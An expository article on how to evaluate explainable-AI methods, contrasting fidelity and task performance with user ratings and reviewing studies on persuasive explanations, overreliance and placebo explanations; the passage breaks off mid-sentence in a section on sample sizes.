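# Measuring AI explanations by fidelity and performance instead of user ratings

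## What do fidelity, task performance and user metrics measure?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It mainly studies black boxes, which are models whose workings users cannot follow directly, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An XAI method adds an explanation to the model's output, such as a short rule, a list of the inputs that counted most, or an image with the decisive region coloured in. Demand for these explanations comes partly from the law. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

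People can like an explanation that is wrong about the model it explains, so researchers have to choose what to measure. User metrics measure the people who see the explanation: their satisfaction, their trust, their sense of having understood, or the accuracy of their decisions. Objective metrics are calculated from the model, the explanation and some data, without asking users. The best known is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four objective metrics and urged XAI researchers to build their user studies around them.

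### A lender and ten applicants

In an invented example, a lender uses a black box to approve or deny loans. Ten people apply, and the lender later learns whether each could have repaid, including those it denied. Real lenders seldom learn this about people they deny. To explain the black box, the lender offers a rule: deny if debt exceeds 40% of income.

| Applicant | Debt as share of income | Black box | Rule | Right answer |
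|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | approve | approve | approve |
| B | 18% | approve | approve | approve |
| C | 22% | approve | approve | deny |
| D | 27% | approve | approve | approve |
| E | 31% | approve | approve | approve |
| F | 36% | approve | approve | approve |
| G | 44% | approve | deny | approve |
| H | 48% | deny | deny | deny |
| I | 55% | deny | deny | approve |
| J | 63% | deny | deny | deny |

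When an explanation produces its own decisions, the simplest way to measure its fidelity is to count how often they match the black box's. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) formally defines fidelity as the number of examples on which the explanation and the black box agree, divided by the total number of examples. The rule and the black box disagree only on applicant G, so the fidelity is 9/10, or 0.9. The disagreement rate, the share of cases in which their outputs differ, is 0.1.

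Task performance is how often the answers are correct. The black box is wrong about C and I, so it scores 0.8. The rule is wrong about C, G and I, so it scores 0.7. The performance gap is the difference, 0.1. Gaps in practice can be much smaller. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an AUC of 0.917 to an interpretable model with an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

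Fidelity does not depend on the last column of the table. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) defines accuracy as how well a model predicts cases it has not seen, and fidelity as how well it imitates the black box. Fidelity treats the black box's outputs as correct, so an explanation with perfect fidelity would repeat the black box's mistakes about C and I.

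The disagreement rate and the performance gap are both 0.1 partly by luck. With only two possible outputs, every disagreement leaves one side right and the other wrong, and here the black box was right in the only disagreement. If the black box had denied C, and C could have repaid, the black box would still have been wrong twice, and the rule would also have been wrong twice, about G and I. The gap would have shrunk to zero, while fidelity would have fallen to 0.8. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) found that existing work nevertheless mainly used the difference in prediction performance as a sign of fidelity.

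A fidelity of 0.9 may satisfy a loan officer who wants a rough idea of how the black box behaves, but an applicant who wants the actual reason for a refusal has more cause to complain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that one cannot trust a black box if 10% of its explanations are wrong. The error rate alone does not require so strict a conclusion. The 0.9 was also measured on only these ten people. If a quarter of next year's applicants resemble G, and the rule matches the black box on everyone else, fidelity drops to 0.75 even though neither the rule nor the black box has changed.

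### Transparent models, surrogates and marked inputs

If the lender replaces the black box with the rule, the rule is a transparent model, one simple enough for people to read and follow. Yang and colleagues credit such models with full fidelity because the explanation is the model itself. Task performance, however, falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

If the lender keeps using the black box and offers the rule as an explanation of it, the rule is a surrogate, a simpler model built afterwards to imitate the black box. The decisions stay as good as they were, but fidelity is now 0.9. Rudin objects on logical grounds that a surrogate matching the original completely would equal it, so nobody would need the original. It therefore matters a good deal whether people are looking at a transparent model or a surrogate, yet Rudin and colleagues complain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that review papers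 have "universally failed" to distinguish designing an interpretable model from explaining a black box.

Many explanations do neither job because they only mark which inputs mattered. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts income, where a person's occupation may matter a lot and body weight very little. For the lender, such an explanation might read "debt: high importance; years in current job: low importance". This doesn't show whether applicant G gets the loan, so researchers can't compare the explanation's decisions with the black box's and count how many match, as with the 9 out of 10. They have to test its fidelity in other ways, such as changing the marked inputs and checking whether the output changes.

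This is the usual case in studies with users. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and found explanations of this type in 58 and rules in 10. Kim and colleagues, who left out image data, reviewed 73 papers and found explanations of this type in 44 and rules generated by a real system in 20.

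### What people say and what people do

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and sorted their measures. The table lists the common ones, with the behavioural measures adapted to the lender.

| User metric | Sample question or measurement |
|---|---|
| **What people say** | |
| Stated trust | "I trust the system's recommendation" (rate agreement) |
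| Felt understanding | "I understand this decision algorithm" (rate agreement) |
| Satisfaction | A questionnaire such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale |
| Felt effort | The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire |
| Perceived fairness | Was the way the software reached its prediction fair? |
| **What people do** | |
| Observed trust | How often does the officer go along with the black box? |
| Tested understanding | Can the officer predict the black box's decision on a new applicant? |
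| Failure prediction | Can the officer tell when the black box will be wrong? |
| The person's own task performance | How many of the officer's final decisions are right? |
| Speed | How long does each decision take? |

A high score on some of these measures is not obviously good. An officer who follows the black box on all ten applicants shows the greatest possible observed trust but also makes both of its mistakes. Rong and colleagues describe a refinement that addresses this by counting agreement with wrong decisions as overtrust and refusal to follow right ones as undertrust.

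Tested understanding is the measure closest to fidelity. It measures what researchers call simulatability, which is how well a person or another model can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanation. An officer who applied the lender's rule mechanically would predict the black box's output correctly nine times in ten. An officer who misread the rule would do worse, and one who had noticed something the rule leaves out might do better, so the score depends on the person as well as the quality of the explanation.

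Rong and colleagues found that people's answers about a model tend to correlate only weakly with their behaviour. People say that they trust a model and then do not follow its suggestions, and what they believe they understand frequently differs from what they can show on a test. Rong and colleagues advise researchers to collect both self-reports and behavioural measures. About half of the papers they reviewed that compared explanations with none, or with random ones, found a gain in trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, another literature review, also reports gains in some studies and none in others, along with cases in which several explanations at once made the task more demanding.

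Some writers call the behavioural measures "objective", which can be confused with Rosenfeld's use of the word. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ratings alone are insufficient and that researchers should measure an explanation's actionability, its ability to change what people do. Behavioural measures are still user metrics because they require people, and a false explanation can change what people do as easily as a true one.

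User studies of AI explanations most often measure trust. Among the 77 studies that Kim and colleagues examined, 46 measured trust in the system, 31 understanding of it, 22 satisfaction with the explanation and 20 performance on the task. They acknowledge that including "trust" and "understandable" in their search terms raised the first two counts. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues did not search for those words in their healthcare review, but they still list 29 of their 82 studies under trust, compared with 23 under users' performance and 11 under satisfaction. They list only one under correctness, which is how well the reasons shown match the model's own reasoning. They included only studies in which people did the assessing, and some developers may have checked fidelity separately, so the count doesn't prove that fidelity is generally neglected. Still, readers of these studies will rarely learn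 whether the explanations users saw were accurate.

Most XAI papers report no tests with users, though the exact share is uncertain. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database and confirmed tests with people in 128, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because their search paired "human" and "user" with words such as "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". They reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), in which about one paper in five had tested with users and a third had offered only anecdotal evidence. Some tests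 with people are also superficial. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that essentially asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

### With experts, with lay people, or with nobody

The standard way of sorting all these evaluations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

Application-grounded evaluation has experts do a real task, or part of one, such as doctors making diagnoses or the lender's officers deciding on loan applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. This kind of evaluation directly tests what the system is for, but it is expensive.

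Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Researchers can show participants two explanations and ask which is better. They can also provide an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, right or wrong. Or they can ask what would have to change to get a different output, such as how much applicant H must reduce her debt to get the loan.

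Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers instead compute a formal property, such as the number of rules or the 0.9 above, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being used. It also suits methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

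Testing explanations with expert users is expensive, and those studies tend to be smaller. In the sample that Kim and colleagues collected, they had 24 participants on average, compared with 165 for studies with lay people who would never use the system. About half of the papers (36 of 73) tested a real task with its intended users. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* describes known weaknesses of the cheaper methods: computed properties do not capture whether users find an explanation understandable or useful, and simplified tasks may be a poor guide to real use.

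User studies are expensive, and even when a user metric rises, it can be unclear what that shows about the explanation. Suppose the lender recruits forty loan officers and gives half of them the 40% rule. Those with the rule report more trust in the black box and make slightly better decisions. The rule may have taught them how the black box works, but any rule might have reassured them, or seeing a debt figure may have made them read the file more carefully. Their ratings also don't show that the rule is false for Applicant G. Kim and colleagues accept that an explanation can misrepresent the model and still strike a user as understandable, trustworthy and sufficient.

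## Why can a good result with users not show that the explanation helped?

Rosenfeld warns that gains like those of the loan officers who saw the 40% rule may reflect confirmation bias. In research on AI explanations, that term covers two problems, one with a study's designers and one with its participants.

### The researcher's bias and the user's

Rosenfeld describes researchers who wrongly hypothesize that a poor explanation is effective, then build a study that confirms it. This can happen without dishonesty, because whoever invents an explanation method usually also picks the task, comparison group, questions and participants, and can easily settle on a combination that makes the method look good. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that ratings may change with the wording of a question and with who answers it, and that researchers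 often claim success without having tested an explanation on the people it is meant for.

Users' confirmation bias is their tendency to accept whatever fits what they already believe. An officer who thinks that debt ruins borrowers will find the 40% rule sensible whether or not the black box uses debt. If the black box relied on the applicant's postcode instead, a true explanation would seem odd to her, and she might well rate it lower than the false one.

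*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more loosely, for people's tendency to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation. Participants saw a photo of a bird with an image classifier's prediction and an explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. When the explanation came from GradCAM, which colours in the regions of the photo that contributed most to the prediction, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Across all the methods and image sets in this test, they believed about 60% of the wrong predictions.

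These figures are weaker evidence of confirmation bias than they seem. Kim, Meister and colleagues chose bird species because few people can tell them apart, and they hid the species names so that participants could not use what they already knew. Participants therefore had little prior belief to confirm, so the test probably measured a general readiness to agree. It also had no comparison group without explanations, because with the names hidden such a group would have had no information to judge by. The 67.2% therefore shows that the explanations failed to put people off wrong predictions, but not that the explanations made people believe those predictions.

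### Explanations that describe and explanations that persuade

If users give higher scores to explanations that suit them, researchers who choose methods by those scores will end up with methods that suit users. Herman (2017) built an argument on this worry in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishing descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive method produces the most faithful explanation possible in a given form, such as a decision tree. A persuasive method gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience.

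Even ordinary simplification makes an explanation "persuasive" in this sense, so the word is not an accusation. In one of Herman's examples, a researcher fits a decision tree 40 levels deep, decides that nobody could follow it, and cuts off everything below the tenth level. The shorter tree is easier to read but probably less faithful. Herman accepts that users need such help but worries that nobody tracks how much fidelity is lost.

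She starts from earlier findings that people trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then at some point an explanation must score better with users for matching their mistaken idea of the model, even as it describes the model less accurately. Publication makes this worse, because methods with top scores get published and other researchers imitate them, which spreads the traits that pleased users through the field. The researchers may not know which traits those were, so they can't remove them later.

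Herman suggests two ways out. One is to build the explanation in two steps. Researchers would first make the most faithful explanation they can and check it by computation, without users, and only then adapt it to people, so that any loss of fidelity shows up between the steps. The other is to write the user's expectations openly into the formula that the method minimises when it fits an explanation. Her example is the term

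C × Σ (what the user expects for case i − what the explanation predicts for case i)²

where C, between 0 and 1, stands for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation's. The larger C is, the harder the term pulls the explanation towards what the user already thinks. That sounds like the very thing she warns against, but at least the pull is now a number that a researcher can see and turn down. Herman admits the practical trouble with this, which is that finding out what users expect is expensive and any trait missing from the formula will still creep in unnoticed.

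Herman ran no experiment, and she words her central premise as an "if". Later studies support part of it. In a study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and Bastani, misleading explanations raised trust in a biased model almost tenfold. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder case. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, with advice from an AI. Some saw highlighted words that a standard explanation method had identified as important to the AI. Others saw phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand because they sounded convincing. The researcher's phrases had no connection to how the AI worked, yet 53% of participants in the beer task found them useful, against 38% for the computed highlights. In the book task, the figures were 50% and 40%. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance,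 and the researcher's phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions. The ratings fit Herman's claim that users' scores favour persuasion, but these studies don't show whether publication has pushed the whole field in that direction.

### How agreement alone raises accuracy

Counting correct decisions can mislead in a similar way to ratings, as a little arithmetic with the lender example shows.

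The black box is right 80% of the time. Suppose that an officer working alone is right 60% of the time, and that she accepts the black box's answer with probability q, whether or not it is right. Otherwise she uses her own judgement. Her accuracy is then

0.8q + 0.6(1 − q)

If she accepts half of the answers, she is right 70% of the time. If an explanation gets her to accept 90% of them, she is right 78% of the time. Her accuracy has risen by eight percentage points without her learning anything about the black box or any applicant, and a confident tone of voice could have had the same effect.

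The gain depends on the black box being more accurate than the officer. If both were right 70% of the time, q would make no difference to her accuracy, and if the black box were worse than her, a persuasive explanation would lower it. A researcher who picks a task at which the AI easily beats people therefore gives an advantage to any explanation that makes them more compliant.

Many researchers have picked such tasks. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy and found that in all eight, the AI alone would have done better. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. By the formula above, people who accepted about 65% of the AI's answers at random would also have reached 74.6%. The participants may not have done this, but we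 can't rule it out from their accuracy.

By the formula, blind acceptance can raise the officer's accuracy to 80% at most, and only if she accepts everything. A person who does better with the AI than either could alone must be combining the two judgements more selectively, so that result would rule out blind acceptance. Bansal and colleagues call such a result complementary performance, and they designed their experiments to make it possible.

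The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the review tasks, they paid participants five cents for each correct decision and a bonus for getting more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. The comparison group was also harder to outperform than usual because it saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

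In all three tasks, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. In the other two tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence either. Bansal and colleagues used online workers and fairly easy material, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. Still, the benefit of explanations disappeared when people could not gain just by agreeing with the AI, which makes the gains in earlier studies look more doubtful.

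### One AI, two tasks, opposite preferences

Which explanation does better can also depend on the task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments with the same 24 photos of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right for 75% of the plates. Participants who got explanations saw one kind for half of the photos and a second kind for the other half. The example-based explanations showed four similar plates whose fat content the AI knew. The rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

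In the first experiment, 183 participants (after exclusions) saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, which tests simulatability. In the second, 102 participants decided about the fat content themselves. Most saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, while the others saw recommendations alone or worked without the AI.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
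| Trust in the AI with example-based explanations (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust in the AI with rule-based explanations (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Kind of explanation that most participants preferred | Example-based (62%) | Rule-based (63%) |
| Correct answers, example-based | 0.64 | 0.78 when the AI was right, 0.63 when it was wrong |
| Correct answers, rule-based | 0.64 | 0.81 when the AI was right, 0.48 when it was wrong |

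People's preferences reversed from one task to the other. Without falsifying any data, a developer of example-based explanations could run the first experiment and report success, and a developer of rule-based explanations could do the same with the second.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. Participants who had to predict what the AI would do had to study the explanations, and they liked the ones that took less thought. People deciding about the food could skip the explanations and follow the recommendation. A third, smaller study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them engage with the explanations, and eight of them preferred the example-based kind, as people had in the prediction task.

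In the decision task, people trusted and preferred ingredient lists over examples, but they caught the AI's mistakes 48% of the time with lists and 63% of the time with examples, so a researcher who measured only trust or preference would have recommended the less helpful explanations.

Which explanation leads to more correct decisions overall depends on how often the AI errs. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and people go on behaving as they did here, the two kinds break even when

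0.78p + 0.63(1 − p) = 0.81p + 0.48(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.83. With an AI that is right less often than that, examples come out ahead, and with a better AI the lists do. So a company could improve its AI, change nothing about the explanations, and find that the worse explanation had become the better one. The threshold is shaky, however, because the difference between 0.78 and 0.81 was not significant. If the true rates were equal, examples would win for any AI that ever made a mistake. People would probably also grow less watchful with an AI that seldom erred.

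Overall, participants in the decision task were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The examples probably helped people notice the AI's mistakes. People who saw examples caught 63% of the mistakes, which is more than the 46% of plates that people got right without help. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people could also have reached 74% by blindly accepting about 97% of its recommendations, but they would then have caught almost none of its mistakes. The evidence is thin, since only 65 people saw explanations and only 18 worked without the AI, and Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people with unexplained recommendations caught the mistakes. They did repeat both experiments, with the same main results.

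### When faithful explanations mislead

Rosenfeld is especially suspicious of positive results for explanations with low fidelity. But two of the most careful experiments on this point suggest that high fidelity does not always protect users from being misled.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the accuracy of a model and the fidelity of its explanations. The models labelled tweets as offensive or not, and were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. High-fidelity explanations highlighted the four words in each tweet that most influenced the model's label, low-fidelity explanations highlighted four random words, and a third version had no highlights. To check fidelity, Papenmeier and colleagues cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the model again. The model gave the same label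 as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time with the high-fidelity words, and about three times in four with the random words.

Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets, described as "very similar", with the model's help. This let Papenmeier and colleagues see when a participant changed an answer to match the model. After exclusions, 286 participants remained across the nine combinations.

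The model's accuracy affected stated trust the most. Every version of a more accurate model earned at least as much trust as every version of a less accurate one, and people distrusted the model that was right 3% of the time whatever it highlighted. For the model that was right 76% of the time, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, while faithful ones left it unchanged, so trust ratings did reflect fidelity in that case. For the best model, trust was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either faithful or random ones, so the ratings did not distinguish between the two.

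People's behaviour with the best model was quite different from their ratings. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people adopted the model's label when they could.

| Model that was right 97% of the time | Changed from a wrong answer to the model's right one | Changed from a right answer to the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Random highlights | 0.19 | 0.17 |
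| Faithful highlights | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Faithful highlights made people slightly more willing to take good advice and much more willing to take bad advice. The last column rests on few observations, because the model was so accurate that each participant saw only about one mistake they could copy, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous. If the pattern is real, accurately showing people which words influenced the model also persuaded them to accept its answer. Herman's two categories would then overlap in practice, since an explanation can be as faithful as possible and still persuade people of something false.

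*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple sum, such as $350,000 for each bathroom plus $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the sum and others saw only the price it produced. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from the display.

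Seeing that the model was a sum with two inputs made people better at predicting its prices. It did not make them follow those prices more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept them. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it ignored the odd combination. People who could see the model's workings corrected this less than people who could not, even though the workings showed exactly where the excess came from. This happened in the first experiment, which used New York prices, and in the second, which used prices typical of the whole country.

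The third experiment asked participants for their own estimates before showing them the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment skipped this step, and the difference returned. It nearly disappeared again among participants who read a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen overloaded people, who then missed the strange layout.

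Rosenfeld cites this study to argue against relying on user studies. He says that its 3,800 participants did not benefit from better explanations, and that more detailed explanations hurt their performance. This is partly right, but the harm was mostly confined to unusual apartments, and it depended on the order of the questions and on whether there was a warning. On ordinary apartments, only participants who saw the workings of all eight inputs did worse than the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalyzed the data from the first two experiments. Low fidelity can't explain the worse performance, because that display showed the model itself and would have received a perfect score on a fidelity metric.

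The study also counts against part of Rosenfeld's argument. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment and reported that several were wrong, so they had not built the study to confirm them. They concluded that designers should test their models on users more, because intuition about what helps people is unreliable.

### Measuring the response to good and bad advice separately

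Defenders of user studies have a strong reply to the worry about blind agreement. Accuracy combines how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice, but a researcher who knows the right answers can measure the two rates separately. An explanation that merely persuades should raise both rates, while one that helps people judge the advice should lead them to accept relatively more of the right advice and less of the wrong.

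An overall score can hide a lot, as the example of the lender's officers shows. As before, the black box is right 80% of the time and an officer alone is right 60% of the time. Assume also that the officer is equally accurate whether the black box is right or wrong.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accuracy when the black box is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
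|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Informative explanation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Both explanations raise her accuracy to 78%. She catches almost none of the black box's mistakes when she sees the persuasive one. With the informative one, she accepts no more advice than before but chooses better which advice to accept. If a study reported only her overall accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good.

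Bansal and colleagues made this comparison with real participants. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as persuasion would. But for book reviews, people who saw the explanations did 5% better than the comparison group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books, so participants learned to rely on it less. The same kind of explanation can evidently persuade people in one task without doing the same harm in another, and it took a study with users to show this.

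Kim, Meister and colleagues remove the advantage of simply agreeing in another way. They show four possible predictions at once, each with its own explanation, and ask which prediction is correct. Someone inclined to believe any explanation has no reason to prefer one of the four and can only guess, which gives 25% accuracy. With GradCAM on bird photos, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. The explanations helped people recognise correct predictions but did not help them find the right answer when the classifier failed. Even so, participants across the HIVE studies said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate, depending on the stakes.

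Better studies of this kind need not cost much. The GradCAM test with four options had 50 participants and cost $70, and its designers have published their materials for others to reuse. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend reusable study designs across the field. Reuse would also limit bias, since developers who must use someone else's task can't choose one that favours their new method. Computed scores are not automatically a good substitute for user studies. Kim, Meister and colleagues tried three scores that measure how well a GradCAM explanation picks out the object in a photo, and found almost no relation between them and people's confidence in the predictions. But those scores do not measure fidelity, so the result doesn't weaken Rosenfeld's case for measuring it.

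To separate good advice from bad, researchers must know the right answers, which real lenders often don't. They also need enough mistakes to study, and a model that is right 97% of the time makes only three per hundred cases. They can add mistakes to the test, but participants will then work with a less reliable model than the one in use and may trust its advice less.

A user's good judgement about advice also does not show that an explanation was true. Suppose the black box wrongly denies applicant I, and the explanation draws the officer's attention to his steady employment. She looks at his file again and approves the loan. The explanation helped her make the right decision, even if the black box never used his employment.

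## Can a placebo explanation separate benefit from bias?

Suppose officers who see the lender's 40% rule trust the black box 0.6 points more on a five-point scale than officers who see no explanation. Part of that gain may come from seeing any explanation at all, and part from the rule's content. A bigger study comparing the same two groups would measure the total gain more precisely, but it could not separate the two parts, because a single difference is not enough to determine both.

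Adding a third group makes the split possible. These officers get a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the applicant, such as "The system reached this decision by analysing the details in the application." If the lender assigns officers to the three groups at random, then

presence effect = average with placebo − average with no explanation

content effect = average with real explanation − average with placebo

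If average trust is 3.0 without an explanation, 3.5 with the placebo and 3.6 with the rule, the presence effect is 0.5 and the content effect is 0.1, so almost any text would have produced most of the gain.

### From a photocopier to a diet app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied this design to AI explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They borrowed it from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was for only five pages, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is not a reason.

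Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, using a mock-up diet app that recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Calculated from the published counts of answers, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 2.9 out of 5 with no explanation, 4.2 with placebos and 4.6 with real explanations. The presence effect (placebo minus no explanation) was therefore 1.3, and the content effect (real minus placebo) was 0.4. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

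Groups of ten give only rough numbers, and Eiband and colleagues did not test them for significance. The salad result is also hard to interpret because of how one placebo was worded. It told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This is a poor reason to choose the meal, but it also promises the best result, and people without explanations never read that promise. All four people who chose the salad in that placebo group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Eiband and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare real explanations with placebos, which is good advice even if the promise affected their own results.

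A description of an AI can work as a placebo even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that a system would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to their mistakes, and others that an AI would adapt it to their pulse and facial expressions, read by webcam, but the difficulty did not adapt for either group. Among the 255 people analysed, those told that the system would adapt to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam description had a significant effect on ratings only in a second experiment, in which 100 people tried both conditions. The number of errors did not change significantly in either experiment.

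*AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people worked faster and better with a fake AI even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance from it. Researchers therefore can't rely on a warning to cancel people's expectations. They need a comparison group with the same expectations, but few studies include one. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for work on placebo effects in human-computer interaction and found 27 relevant publications, only four of which compared a working system with a sham one.

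### An explanation borrowed from another week

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used all three groups, but its participants were two large language models (LLMs), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for lay readers. A separate model had forecast a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. The LLMs had to judge whether each forecast was off by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or more, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

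The same two LLMs wrote the real explanations, short texts about which inputs had raised or lowered that week's forecast. For the placebo, Lukassen and colleagues shuffled these texts so that each week's forecast came with the explanation for a different week.

| | None | Placebo | Real | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.450 (54 of 120) | 0.458 (110 of 240) | 0.479 (115 of 240) | +0.008 | +0.021 |
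| Confidence, both LLMs | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 | +0.09 | +0.19 |

Lukassen and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups (p = 0.71), using a regression that allowed some weeks to be harder than others. Here, p is the probability of differences at least this large if the explanations had no effect. This result does not show that the content effect is zero. They also calculated a 43.1% probability that real and placebo explanations were practically equivalent, far below the 95% they required.

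The abstract attributes the rise in confidence to the presence of text and not to its content, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. Confidence was clearly higher with real explanations than with none (p = 0.0015). The presence effect narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.051), and the content effect was not significant (p = 0.12), so a real content effect remains possible. The results also differed between the two LLMs. Content accounted for about two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's rise in confidence, while GPT-4o's confidence was slightly higher with the wrong week's explanation than with the right one.

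The explanations' content had little chance to help in this task. All three groups also saw the forecasting model's inputs, its typical error and the numerical contribution of each input, so the explanations mostly restated this information in prose. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were off by 5–15%. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored 0.483, better than any of the groups.

A placebo would have been more revealing in another experiment, where Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model absurd inputs and asked the LLMs whether its forecasts were reliable. The LLMs spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them. The researchers suspect that the explanations made absurd inputs sound sensible, which would be a content effect. But any fluent text might have been just as reassuring, and this experiment had no placebo group to rule that out.

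### How many judgements does a small effect need?

The content effect on accuracy was 2.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size, at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, each group needs

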